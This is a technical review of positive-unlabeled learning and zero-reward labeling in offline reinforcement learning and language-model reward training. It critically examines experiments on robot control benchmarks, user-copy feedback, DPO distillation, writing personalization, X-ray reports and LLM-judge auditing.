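The policy improvement is what the learner gains by departing from the recorded behavior. Sampling error comes from having few examples of a state, and it shrinks with the square root of their number. A pool 100 times as large as the labeled set therefore cuts it about tenfold, if the pool covers the same states and the policy strays no further from the data. The reward bias is the cost of the wrong zeros:

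1/(1 − γ) · Σ [d^β(x) − d^π(x)] · (1 − f(x)) · r(x).

Here x is a state-action pair, r(x) is its true reward, and d^β(x) and d^π(x) are how often x occurs in the data and under the policy. The fraction of transitions at x that are labeled is f(x). Since unlabeled transitions have a reward of zero, the average recorded reward is f(x)·r(x), and (1 − f(x))·r(x) is missing. The missing reward adds to the bias only where x occurs more often in the data than under the policy, so the zeros do harm when they lead the agent to give up good behavior.

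Sampling error can grow with the square of the time horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the reward bias grows only linearly. Yu and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the benefit of adding many unlabeled logs can outweigh the harm from their incorrect zero rewards.

### When the labels are a random sample

If the labeled and unlabeled transitions have the same distribution, f is constant and the reward bias becomes (1 − f)(V^β − V^π), which is negative whenever the policy outperforms the average recorded behavior. In that case the wrong labels do no harm, and the larger dataset reduces the sampling error. The distributions match when a developer can score only part of a log and chooses that part at random.

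This is the offline version of random labeling under SCAR. Zero-filling multiplies every reward by f, just as the naive classifier multiplies q(x) by c. Under SCAR, labels on a random sample of the successes are enough, so the developer doesn't have to score any failures.

The rescaling is harmless on its own, but CQL's penalty doesn't shrink with the rewards, so it has more influence relative to them. Yu and colleagues tested this case on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a million transitions from an expert policy, of which 1 percent kept their rewards. The agent scored 108.4, compared with 112.3 when every reward was correct and 77.1 when it trained on only the labeled 1 percent. The stronger penalty did little damage here, but it pushes the agent to stay close to the data, which is hardly a problem when the data come from an expert.

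### Separating bad labels from bad data

The most striking success came from AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. The labeled data were 10,000 expert transitions. On the medium maze, labeled data alone gave a score of 17.2, and adding a large log with zero rewards raised it to 82.7. True rewards for the whole log gave 83.1, so the wrong labels barely lowered the score. They lowered it more on the large maze, where zero rewards gave 33.1 and true rewards gave 50.2, but labeled data alone gave only 0.7.

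The runs with true rewards show whether a poor result comes from the zeros or from the added data. The table gives Yu and colleagues' hopper scores with 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled only | Zero rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
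| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |

With expert labeled data and a medium pool, zero rewards lowered the score by 12 points, but true rewards did no better, so the data caused the drop. With medium labeled data and a random pool, adding the pool with true rewards raised the score from 28.7 to 38.9, while zero rewards scored 29 points lower than true rewards. The random data were therefore useful, and the wrong labels caused the failure. Yu and colleagues instead attribute it to the random data adding neither good trajectories nor much coverage.

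In the last row, the agent scored 95.9 even though the only rewards in the data belonged to random behavior and all the expert behavior had a reward of zero. The labels can't explain that score, but a conservative learner stays close to its data, and 99 percent of the data came from an expert. When Yu and colleagues cut the expert pool to 10,000 transitions, as many as the random ones, the score fell to 10.0, compared with 71.9 for true rewards.

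They also propose a remedy that keeps the zero rewards but gives more weight to unlabeled transitions whose estimated Q-values are high compared with those of the labeled data. This raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2 with medium labeled data and a random pool, and from 64.8 to 78.1 with expert labeled data and a medium pool. On the large AntMaze, it raised the score from 33.1 to 47.1.

### More false negatives, better policies

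Zero rewards can work even when most of the unlabeled behavior is good. Yu and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. For each of four tasks with doors and drawers, they also trained the agent on the logs of the other three, with all the rewards in those logs set to zero. About 60 percent of this shared data satisfied the task being learned. The agents succeeded 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent with true rewards and 33 percent without the shared logs.

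They then filtered the shared data to vary how much of it was successful. Agents succeeded 21 percent of the time when 5 percent of the data was successful, 54 percent when 50 percent was, and 57 percent when 90 percent was. The policies improved or held steady even as more of the labels became wrong, because a conservative learner benefits from good data whatever its reward labels.

Zero rewards did well on average but poorly on the "close the door" task. The door usually started out closed in the other tasks' logs, so 99 percent of the data shared with this task counted as successful. The agent closed the door only 12 percent of the time with zero rewards, compared with 48 percent with true rewards and 99 percent with a reward model trained on the labeled data. The results for zero rewards and true rewards varied a lot between runs.

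### How conservatism protects against wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, some on the true rewards and others on rewards that were all zero, random, or the negative of the true ones. On some hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards outperformed agents trained on the true ones.

Their explanation is that a sufficiently conservative method solves a constrained problem. It maximizes whatever reward it gets, but only among policies that stay within the recorded behavior in the long run. If all such policies are good, the reward can't do much harm. This is true of logs from an expert. It can also be true of logs from a poor walker, if each recording stops when the robot falls, because staying within the data then means staying upright. (For the wrong-reward tests, Li and colleagues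 removed the final transitions of such recordings, which leaves the fall itself outside the data.)

The protection weakened when the logs came from many different policies, because an agent could then stay within the data and still do badly. It also weakened on halfcheetah, a simulated running robot whose recordings all have the same length, where agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behavior in the log. The protection also depended on the learning method. With wrong rewards on the datasets for a two-legged walker, CQL, which Yu and colleagues used, failed almost completely, while two provably conservative methods did better.

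Hopper is a weak test of reward labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that setting all rewards to zero on the medium hopper data reduced an agent's return only from 1,152 to 964. In a medium-sized maze, where the logged agent travels to random goals, the return fell from 135 to 35, below a random policy's 45. Yu and colleagues' AntMaze result is more convincing than their hopper results if its logs are similarly varied.

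Li and colleagues suggest measuring this protection directly. A developer trains agents on zero, random and negated rewards, takes the worst of their three scores, and computes

best possible score / (best possible score − worst score).

If the best possible score is 100, the result is 5 when the worst agent scores 80 and 1.25 when it scores 20. The labels matter a great deal in the second case. The developer has to run the agents and score them to learn which case applies, and the scoring may require the missing judgments.

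### Why overestimates are easier to exploit

Another advantage of zero rewards over a learned reward is that they never overestimate. Suppose a log contains nine ways of putting a cup on a shelf, and three of them work. Zero-filling gives two of these three a reward of 0, but the third keeps its reward of 1, so the agent chooses it and succeeds. A learned reward might score eight of the nine correctly but give one failing method 1.1. That is one mistake instead of two, but the agent chooses the failing method. Underestimates mislead the agent only if they affect every good option, while a single overestimate can be enough.

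In Yu and colleagues' bound, using a learned reward r̂ replaces the missing reward (1 − f(x))·r(x) with the error r(x) − r̂(x). The policy is trained to reach states where r̂ is high, so it visits overestimated states more often than they appear in the data, which adds to the bias. When unlabeled data get zero rewards instead, the states that the policy visits more often reduce the bias.

Underestimating rewards is dangerous when it makes the best option look worse than a mediocre one, as with the two routes to the shelf. This can happen if the best behavior makes up much of the unlabeled data.

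On both AntMaze mazes, all three learned rewards that Yu and colleagues tried scored 0. Two, VICE and the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, trained classifiers that treated the unlabeled data as negatives. The third learned only from the labeled data. None used a PU correction, so the results show that zero rewards can beat naive classifiers, but they don't test zero rewards against PU learning. On hopper with a medium pool, the gap narrowed when the number of labeled expert transitions rose from 10,000 to 20,000. The learned reward's score rose from 51.7 to 96.7, and the score with zero rewards rose from 64.4 to 99.2.

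### A mixed pool where zeros failed

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* tested a PU reward in a method called offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL). ORIL learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabeled trajectories, scores all the data with it, and then trains a policy offline.

The experiments used four tasks in which a simulated robot arm moves blocks, with camera images as input. Each task had 8,000 recorded episodes, about a quarter of them successful. Each successful episode had a one in sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so the SCAR assumption held by design. The remaining successes and all the failures went into the unlabeled pool. Every episode lasted 400 steps, and a solved task earned a reward of 1 per step.

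These are the average returns on the task called Slide:

| Training method | Return |
|---|---|
| Flat rewards: 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the pool | 58 |
| Copying all recorded actions, no reward | 103 |
| Plain learned reward, pool labeled negative | 173 |
| Copying only the demonstrations | 181 |
| PU reward | 214 |
| Learned reward with a check on opening frames | 224 |
| True rewards | 312 |

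Flat rewards did worse than copying all the logged behavior, including failures. Learning a reward raised the return by 115 points over flat rewards, and the PU correction added another 41, so most of the gain came from having a reward model that could generalize. TRAIL's check on opening frames did about as well as PU learning on Slide, but on a banana-stacking task it scored 178, compared with 257 for the PU reward and 232 for the learned reward without the correction. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

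To keep the plain reward model from memorizing the data, the researchers randomly altered the images and trained the model on half of the unlabeled data, although they used it to score all of that data. The PU version had the same safeguards and used the unbiased risk estimate, without the non-negative floor that Xu and Denil used in their online experiments.

The class prior was 0.5 on every task, although only about a quarter of the episodes reportedly succeeded. If that share is right, the ideal PU reward gives the top score to any state with a success probability of at least one half. The number of demonstrations leaves some doubt about the share, however. One in sixteen successful episodes was used as a demonstration, so a success rate of a quarter would have produced about 125 demonstrations per task, but there were between 161 and 298. The highest count implies that about 60 percent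 of the episodes succeeded on that task. The researchers tried no other prior, so it's unclear how much of the remaining gap to true rewards a better one would close.

### Why the two studies disagree

Training with zero rewards scored within half a point of training with true rewards on the medium AntMaze, while training with flat rewards achieved less than a fifth of the true-reward return on Slide. The biggest difference is the information in the labeled rewards. Yu and colleagues kept the true reward of every labeled transition, so on a task with a goal, the labels show which step reached it. ORIL's flat rewards give 1 to every state of a demonstration, including the opening frames before the arm has done anything, so they don't distinguish progress from waiting within a demonstration.

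In theory, flat rewards should still have worked. If a quarter of the episodes succeed and one success in sixteen is a demonstration, the average reward is 1/16 for states that occur only in successes, 1/64 for opening frames, and 0 for states that occur only in failures. These averages rank the states correctly, and their scale doesn't affect ORIL's learner, which copies a recorded action only if its Q-value exceeds that of the policy's own action.

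But those averages require many examples of the same state, and a network that can tell every camera image apart may memorize the individual labels instead. The ORIL paper likens flat rewards to a reward model that has completely overfitted. Zero rewards can still work with camera images, though. On ten simulated tasks of lifting and placing objects from camera input, Yu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 67 percent with zero rewards and 66 percent with true ones. Their labeled data showed which steps had succeeded.

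Another reason zero rewards worked well in Yu and colleagues' experiments is that the 10,000 labeled transitions covered little of the maze, so adding a large unlabeled log helped a lot even with wrong rewards. In ORIL, the demonstrations were complete successful episodes chosen at random, and copying them alone already gave a return of 181 on Slide. The unlabeled log had less to add, and an agent had to distinguish the log's successes from its failures to benefit.

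Conservatism probably also helped less on Slide. An agent that stays within a set of mostly failed episodes can still fail, and because all episodes had the same length, nothing in the recordings indicated which ones were good. The two studies used different learners, tasks and labels, and no experiment changed these one at a time, so it is uncertain how much each difference mattered.

### Lower bounds instead of zeros

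A reward model can be made cautious without setting everything to zero. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train several networks on the labeled rewards and use

r̂(x) = max{μ(x) − k·σ(x), 0},

where μ(x) is the networks' average prediction, σ(x) is their standard deviation and k sets the degree of caution. With k = 2, an average of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.6 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0 if it is 0.5. Where the labeled data provide little information, the method falls back on zero-filling. Elsewhere it keeps most of the predicted reward. Hu and colleagues' theory also separates what the pool can and can't do. Unlabeled transitions reduce uncertainty about where actions lead, but uncertainty about the reward depends only on the labeled data. They report that their method does significantly better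 than both zero-filling and plain reward prediction.

*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a lower bound on the reward, but drops the usual lower bounds on Q-values or on the model of the environment. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) asks which states a developer should label on a limited budget, but still fills in the other rewards with zeros. A follow-up from the same group replaces the zeros with Hu and colleagues' cautious reward. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) selects states for labeling where the reward model is uncertain and from which the agent can reach other states that look valuable.

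On a medium-sized maze with two million transitions, the proposed selection method needed reward labels for 0.20 percent of the states to reach 95 percent of the performance with full labels, while random selection needed 2.25 percent. On halfcheetah, the figures were 0.71 and 7.06 percent. The labels were exact rewards from a simulator, which people can't always provide. Every selection method in the comparison used the cautious reward model, so the results don't show how well assigning zero reward to unlabeled states would have worked with the same labels.

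These methods also need labeled examples with low rewards. If a developer has only successes, every labeled reward is 1, and a regression model can learn to predict 1 everywhere. Its networks would then make the same predictions, so the uncertainty penalty would have no effect. Learning from successes alone requires comparing them with the unlabeled pool, as in PU learning, or some other way to judge behavior.

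Researchers in offline imitation have recently looked for such sources. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning Through State-level Trajectory Stitching* (2025) describes an earlier method, DWBC, that uses PU learning to pick out expert-like behavior from a mixed log. According to the paper, discriminators measure only how similar states are to the expert's, so it instead uses a simple model of the environment to search for useful behavior. In *MisoDICE*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) start with no known expert data. They use language models and preference learning to identify the expert-quality trajectories, then train a team of agents on the result.

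*Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) adds examples of bad behavior. In one of its halfcheetah tests, the developer has one expert trajectory, ten known bad ones from a random policy, and a pool of 30 expert trajectories mixed with the full random dataset. The bad examples represent the pool's failures well because they come from the same policy as most of the pool. This is hard to arrange with a real robot.

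## Language models trained on user silence and on their own answers

Chatbot companies also have large logs, but users rate very few of the answers in them. If a developer trains a reward model on what people did with those answers, every answer that nobody copied or liked becomes a pseudo-negative. A language model's own answers become pseudo-negatives when a training method marks them as worse than a single reference answer.

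### Why a user might not copy a good answer

Wang and colleagues developed a method called ImplicitRM for learning from copied answers. Because a copy in their model requires both liking the answer and acting on that, there are four groups:

| Group | User likes the answer | User would copy it if they liked it | Copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, active | yes | yes | yes |
| Negative, active | no | yes | no |
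| Positive, passive | yes | no | no |
| Negative, passive | no | no | no |

An uncopied answer could belong to any of the last three groups. Two small networks on top of a frozen language model estimate q(x), the probability that the user likes the answer, and the propensity e(x), the probability that the user copies an answer they like. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is (1 − e)q/(1 − eq). This is Elkan and Noto's weight for unlabeled examples, with a propensity that varies between answers instead of a constant c. If q = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the weight is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

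Training repeats three steps:

1. Use the current estimates of q and e to compute the group probabilities of each uncopied answer.
2. Train the reward network, counting copied answers as good and each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad (0.43 and 0.57 in the example).
3. Train the propensity network in the same way, with "active" and "passive" as the labels.

Wang and colleagues prove that the reward network's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. But those probabilities are computed from the method's own estimates of q and e, so the proof assumes that the hardest part of the learning has already succeeded. The copying data determine only the product e·q, and the objective does not distinguish the two networks. They have the same design, and their losses are the same except that q and e are swapped, so swapping their outputs would fit the data equally well. If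 both networks start with the same output for an answer and can fit each answer separately, the updates keep them equal as both approach the square root of the copying rate. An answer copied 25 percent of the time would then get q = e = 0.5, whatever the true values are.

### The accuracy results

Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with 15 other ways of training the reward model. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

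| Dataset | Unlabeled counts as bad | Non-negative PU estimator | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three. Its lead was largest when few good answers had labels. On UltraFeedback, it beat naive labeling by about 0.65 when a tenth of the good answers were labeled and by about 0.10 when nine tenths were.

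R² exaggerates the harm of naive labeling, however, because it falls when a reward has the wrong scale, even if the ranking is right. Suppose half of all answers are good, SCAR holds, and a naive model separates good from bad perfectly. It gives every good answer the score c and every bad one 0, so its R² is 1 − 2(1 − c)². That is 0.98 for c = 0.9, 0.50 for c = 0.5 and −0.62 for c = 0.1, although the ranking is perfect each time. At c = 0.5, replacing c with its square root would raise R² from 0.50 to 0.83 without changing the order of any two answers. The paper's other measures, two kinds of average error, also depend on scale. The paper reports no measure of ranking such as AUC.

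Two reduced versions of ImplicitRM were meant to show which part of the method matters. One assumes that users never like an answer they don't copy, and the other freezes the propensity network. Their R² values on PKU-SafeRLHF were 0.68 and 0.65, but the paper's table and text differ on which version got which. In the text, freezing the propensity network lowered R² by 12.8 percent on PKU-SafeRLHF and 29.8 percent on HelpSteer, but these two figures match different rows of the table.

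The first version counts every copied answer as good and every uncopied one as bad, so by the paper's formula its reward network has the same loss as naive labeling. Yet it scored higher than naive labeling's 0.55, whichever row belongs to it. Something other than the loss, perhaps tuning, therefore accounts for at least 40 percent of ImplicitRM's gain over naive labeling on this dataset and at least half on the other two.

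### Did the simulated users have a selection bias?

The three datasets contain explicit ratings, which Wang and colleagues used to simulate copying. According to the appendix, a simulated user acts with probability 0.5^(1−Y*), where Y* is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The probability is therefore 1 for every good answer and 0.5 for every bad one, though the 0.5 has no effect because users never copy bad answers. The researchers then hid or restored labels at random to reach a target label frequency. Every good answer was thus equally likely to be labeled, so SCAR held and the experiment had none of the selection bias that ImplicitRM is supposed to correct.

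The description could also mean that the formula used the original ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The propensity would then vary among good answers, but it would rise with quality, so the ranking would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues take the drop in performance from freezing the propensity network as evidence that propensities varied. But freezing an untrained network would also hurt performance if the true propensity were constant, because the network would probably output the wrong constant. Their results also don't show that the SCAR assumption caused the non-negative estimator's worse performance, because they don't report the class prior they used for that estimator or whether they adapted its formula to a single pool.

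### From the reward model to the policy

Wang and colleagues used reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two language models for 20 steps, then measured how often the fine-tuned models responded safely to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of 2,000 requests designed to get around safety training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.84 with the naive reward and 0.93 with ImplicitRM. The smaller Qwen3 scored 0.91 and 0.98.

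This is better evidence for ImplicitRM than R² is. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), normally standardizes rewards within each prompt, as GAD does. This removes any difference in scale, so the two rewards must have differed in some other way. But the language model that judged safety counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would score 1. The paper doesn't test whether the models still answered harmless requests, and it gives neither their scores before training nor an error range.

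The simulated feedback also makes safety look easier to learn than it would be from real users. In the simulation, users copied only harmless answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for malware is more likely to copy the malware than the refusal, so a reward model trained on real copies could learn to score harmful answers above refusals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a smaller version of this problem, which is that people sometimes click by mistake.

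GRPO's comparison within each prompt also changes which selection biases matter. Wang and colleagues motivate their method by observing that people copy answers to factual questions but rarely copy casual conversation. If a satisfied user's propensity to copy depends only on the prompt, it multiplies the rewards of all answers to that prompt by the same factor, and GRPO removes it. The bias does harm when the propensity differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a programming question gets an explanation that 90 percent of users like and a block of code that 60 percent like. If satisfied users copy the explanation 10 percent of the time and the code 50 percent of the time, the naive rewards are 0.09 and 0.30. Training would then favor answers that are easy to paste, even when fewer people like them.

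### When a correct answer loses to the reference

The second source of pseudo-negatives needs no users. A developer collects one good answer to each prompt, often from a stronger model, and has the model being trained write its own. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can then learn from the pair with the reference marked "preferred" and the model's answer marked "rejected". DPO has no separate reward model. It treats

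r(x, a) = β log[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)]

as the reward for answer a to prompt x, where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β is a constant. Minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, raises the probability of the reference relative to that of the model's own answer. If the model already solves 70 percent of the problems, 70 percent of its rejected answers are false negatives.

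With unlimited pairs, the best reward for an answer is the logarithm of a ratio: how often the teacher gives that answer divided by how often the student does. Suppose a math problem has two correct methods. The teacher uses method A 80 percent of the time, and the student starts by using A and B equally. The best reward is then log 4 higher for A than for B, and the student ends up using A 4^(1/β) times as often as B. With β = 1, it matches the teacher's proportions. With β = 0.5, it uses A about 94 percent of the time, and with β = 0.1, it almost never uses B, even though B is correct. The reward for a method the teacher never uses falls without limit.

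A discriminator that keeps learning would start to favor B once the student used it too rarely. Fixed pairs don't correct the student this way, although short training runs usually stop long before reaching the limit.

Three papers from 2026 apply PU learning to problems of this kind: *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues), and Kobayashi and colleagues' paper on X-ray reports.

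| Application | Positive | Unlabeled | Source of the class prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models learning from a large one | the teacher's single answer | several answers by the student | none; the student's own scores serve as weights |
| Imitating one person's writing | that person's texts | other people's texts | Elkan and Noto's average, applied to text embeddings |
| X-ray reports | findings the report mentions | findings it doesn't mention | best-bin estimator or radiologists' labels |

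### Learning from one teacher answer

The distillation method is meant for organizations that run small models on their own computers and can't afford to have a large model judge every answer. The teacher writes one answer per prompt, and the student writes several. With the teacher's answer in view, the student then scores all of them, including the teacher's. If r is the student's score for one of its own answers minus its score for the teacher's answer, that answer gets a weight proportional to

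σ(γr) · exp(r/τ),

where γ and τ are constants. With both set to 1, three answers that score 0, 1 and 2 points below the teacher's get 81, 16 and 3 percent of the weight. Training moves the student's relative probabilities for the three answers toward these weights. An answer that scores as well as the teacher's is no longer a negative, and several equally good answers get equal weight.

Unlike the corrected risk, the method doesn't estimate a class prior or subtract anything. The paper proves that the weights preserve the order of the student's scores and concentrate on its highest-scoring answers, but not that those scores are right. If the student gives a low score to a correct solution because it looks unlike the teacher's, the method makes that solution less likely, just as naive labeling would.

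In the main experiments, a large language model compared each student's answers with those of GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the student won, counting each tie as half a win.

| Task and student | Fine-tuned on teacher answers | DPO, student's answer rejected | PU method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and probability, Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | 46 | 58 |
| Geometry, Qwen2.5 7B | 61 | 46 | 72 |
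| Geometry, Llama 3 8B | 46 | 40 | 64 |
| A writing task, Llama 3 8B | 48 | 68 | 83 |

On the math tasks, training the student to reject its own answers left it worse than fine-tuning alone. This would make sense if many of the rejected answers were correct. But on the writing task shown here, where prompts also have many good answers, the same procedure helped Llama considerably. Besides labeling answers differently, the PU method used several student answers per prompt, while naive DPO used one.

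A version of DPO that ranked several student answers against each other, again with the teacher's answer in view, won 63 percent of the geometry comparisons with Qwen. Most of the improvement over naive DPO therefore didn't require the PU weights. It could have come from the larger number of answers or from no longer rejecting all of them.

Win rates can't show whether naive DPO made the student avoid correct but unusual solutions. A developer could test this by sampling 50 answers to each problem before and after training and counting the distinct correct methods. If the student uses fewer correct methods after training while its accuracy on a single attempt stays the same, the training has reduced its variety.

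### Other people's writing as a negative example

A personalized language model should write the way a particular person does. Ma and colleagues start from binary classifier optimization (BCO), which trains a language model on single texts marked good or bad and needs no pairs. They mark the target person's texts as good and other people's as bad, which is meant to teach the model what makes that person's writing distinctive. But most features of other people's writing, such as correct grammar and the usual form of a product review, are also acceptable to the target person, and naive training penalizes these shared features too.

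Their method, C-BPO, subtracts the shared part. If L_target(bad) and L_others(bad) are the average losses when the texts of each group count as bad, it minimizes

L_target(good) + max{0, L_others(bad) − α·L_target(bad)}/(1 − α).

This is the non-negative PU estimator, except that good and bad texts get equal total weight. The researchers choose α with Elkan and Noto's average, which tends to be too high when the classes overlap. The correction is needed here because the classes do overlap.

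The theory fits this application only loosely. PU learning assumes that the pool contains some complete positive examples, but here the pool consists of other people's reviews, none of them written by the target person. Ma and colleagues recognize this and reinterpret α as the degree of overlap between people's preferences. With that reinterpretation, the corrected loss is a reasonable heuristic but is not guaranteed to be unbiased.

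They tested it on five writing tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | Fine-tuned on the person's texts | BCO, others' texts count as bad | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Online posts | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
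| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

Treating other people's texts as negatives without the correction did slightly worse on every task than using no negatives, but with the correction the same texts gave a modest gain. Two further results support the explanation. The best value of α was higher when the other people wrote more like the target person, as expected if α measures overlap. The researchers also trained a model on a group of similar writers and then personalized it for one of them. BCO made the other writers' texts much less probable, and C-BPO reduced this effect.

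This is direct evidence that naive negatives suppress acceptable text, although it concerns one randomly chosen person in a group selected for its similarity. The experiment also measures only the probability of existing texts, so it doesn't show whether the model's generated text becomes less varied or less correct.

### Findings that disappear from X-ray reports

Kobayashi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of changed behavior, because findings missing from a report are easy to count. A model trained on incomplete reports may learn to leave out findings it could detect.

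A language model creates each training pair by editing a draft report to include or omit one finding. If the radiologist's report mentions the finding, DPO training favors the version that includes it. If the report doesn't mention the finding, naive training favors the version that omits it, which is wrong whenever the finding was present but the radiologist left it out. Positive-unlabeled (PU) training applies the corrected risk to these preferences.

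In an example from the paper's appendix, a batch contains 32 X-rays whose reports mention a finding and 32 whose reports don't, but a fifth of the second group also show it. On every X-ray that shows the finding, the model favors mentioning it with probability 0.9. With correct labels, these X-rays would push the model toward mentioning the finding with a strength of 0.06. Under the PU loss, those whose reports mention the finding push toward mentioning it with a strength of 0.15, and those whose reports omit it push against with 0.09, which leaves the same 0.06. The paper's formula for naive DPO gives 0.10 toward and 0.18 against, so the model learns to mention the finding less often on X-rays that show it.

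When the researchers deleted 30 percent of the mentions of an enlarged heart, the naive model reported 68 percent of the true cases and the PU model reported 78 percent. The PU model also raised more false alarms, getting 87 percent of the normal X-rays right compared with the naive model's 91 percent. For fluid around the lungs, the naive model reported 73 percent of cases and the PU model 76 percent. With fewer deletions, the naive model had reported only 69 percent, so the damage didn't grow steadily with the number of missing mentions. The researchers used the correct class prior and deleted mentions at random, which are the best conditions for PU learning.

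Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two versions on real reports, using two hospital datasets and three models. Averaged over three findings, the PU version had a higher F1 score in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.03. The test labels came from the hospitals' own reports, and the comparison used only cases where a report clearly stated that a finding was present or absent. The researchers say they can't yet be certain of a consistent improvement on the smaller set of 500 X-rays that radiologists judged independently.

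Ordinary imitation changed behavior much more. Fine-tuning on the reports from one of the hospitals lowered the share of the three findings that the models reported from 73 to 66 percent, 82 to 66 percent and 85 to 65 percent. The models' wording also became much closer to that of the original reports, so measures of word overlap such as ROUGE improved even though the models missed more findings. This is a reason for caution about the personalization results too.

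### Correcting a language model that acts as judge

Developers often have one language model judge which of two answers is better, then use its decisions to train or evaluate another model. People check only some of these decisions. In *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) treat preferences verified by people as positives and the judge's unchecked decisions as unlabeled. A "good" example is a decision that people would agree with.

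Their method, PUAudit, works in three steps:

1. Represent each decision by the difference between the embeddings of the winning and losing answers. The embeddings come from an existing reward model.
2. Match the unchecked decisions to the verified ones as closely as possible, but match only a fraction m of them. This technique is called partial optimal transport.
3. Reverse every decision whose match is weak.

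The fraction m corresponds to the class prior. Zhang and colleagues estimate it by checking how often the judge agrees with people on a held-out sample.

The benefit depended on the judge. With Mistral, agreement with people rose on all six types of question, by 8 to 26 percentage points. With Qwen2.5, it rose by 2 to 7 points on four types and fell by less than a point on the other two. With Llemma, a small model specialized in mathematics, it fell from 64 to 52 percent on a set of only 172 math questions. When Zhang and colleagues altered answers in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as making them longer or more emotional, the judges agreed with people much less often. PUAudit recovered much of the lost agreement.

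The largest gain was on Mistral's weakest type of question, where agreement rose from 37.6 to 63.5 percent. Reversing every original decision would have given nearly the same result, 62.4 percent, because the researchers had excluded ties.

PU learning is also probably unnecessary for this problem. Every comparison that a person has checked also provides a verified negative, since choosing the other answer would have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues object that a reversed pair is not the same as an error the judge actually made. But the held-out sample they use to estimate m contains such errors, and a developer could train an ordinary classifier on them. The reward model that supplies the embeddings had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the PU method.
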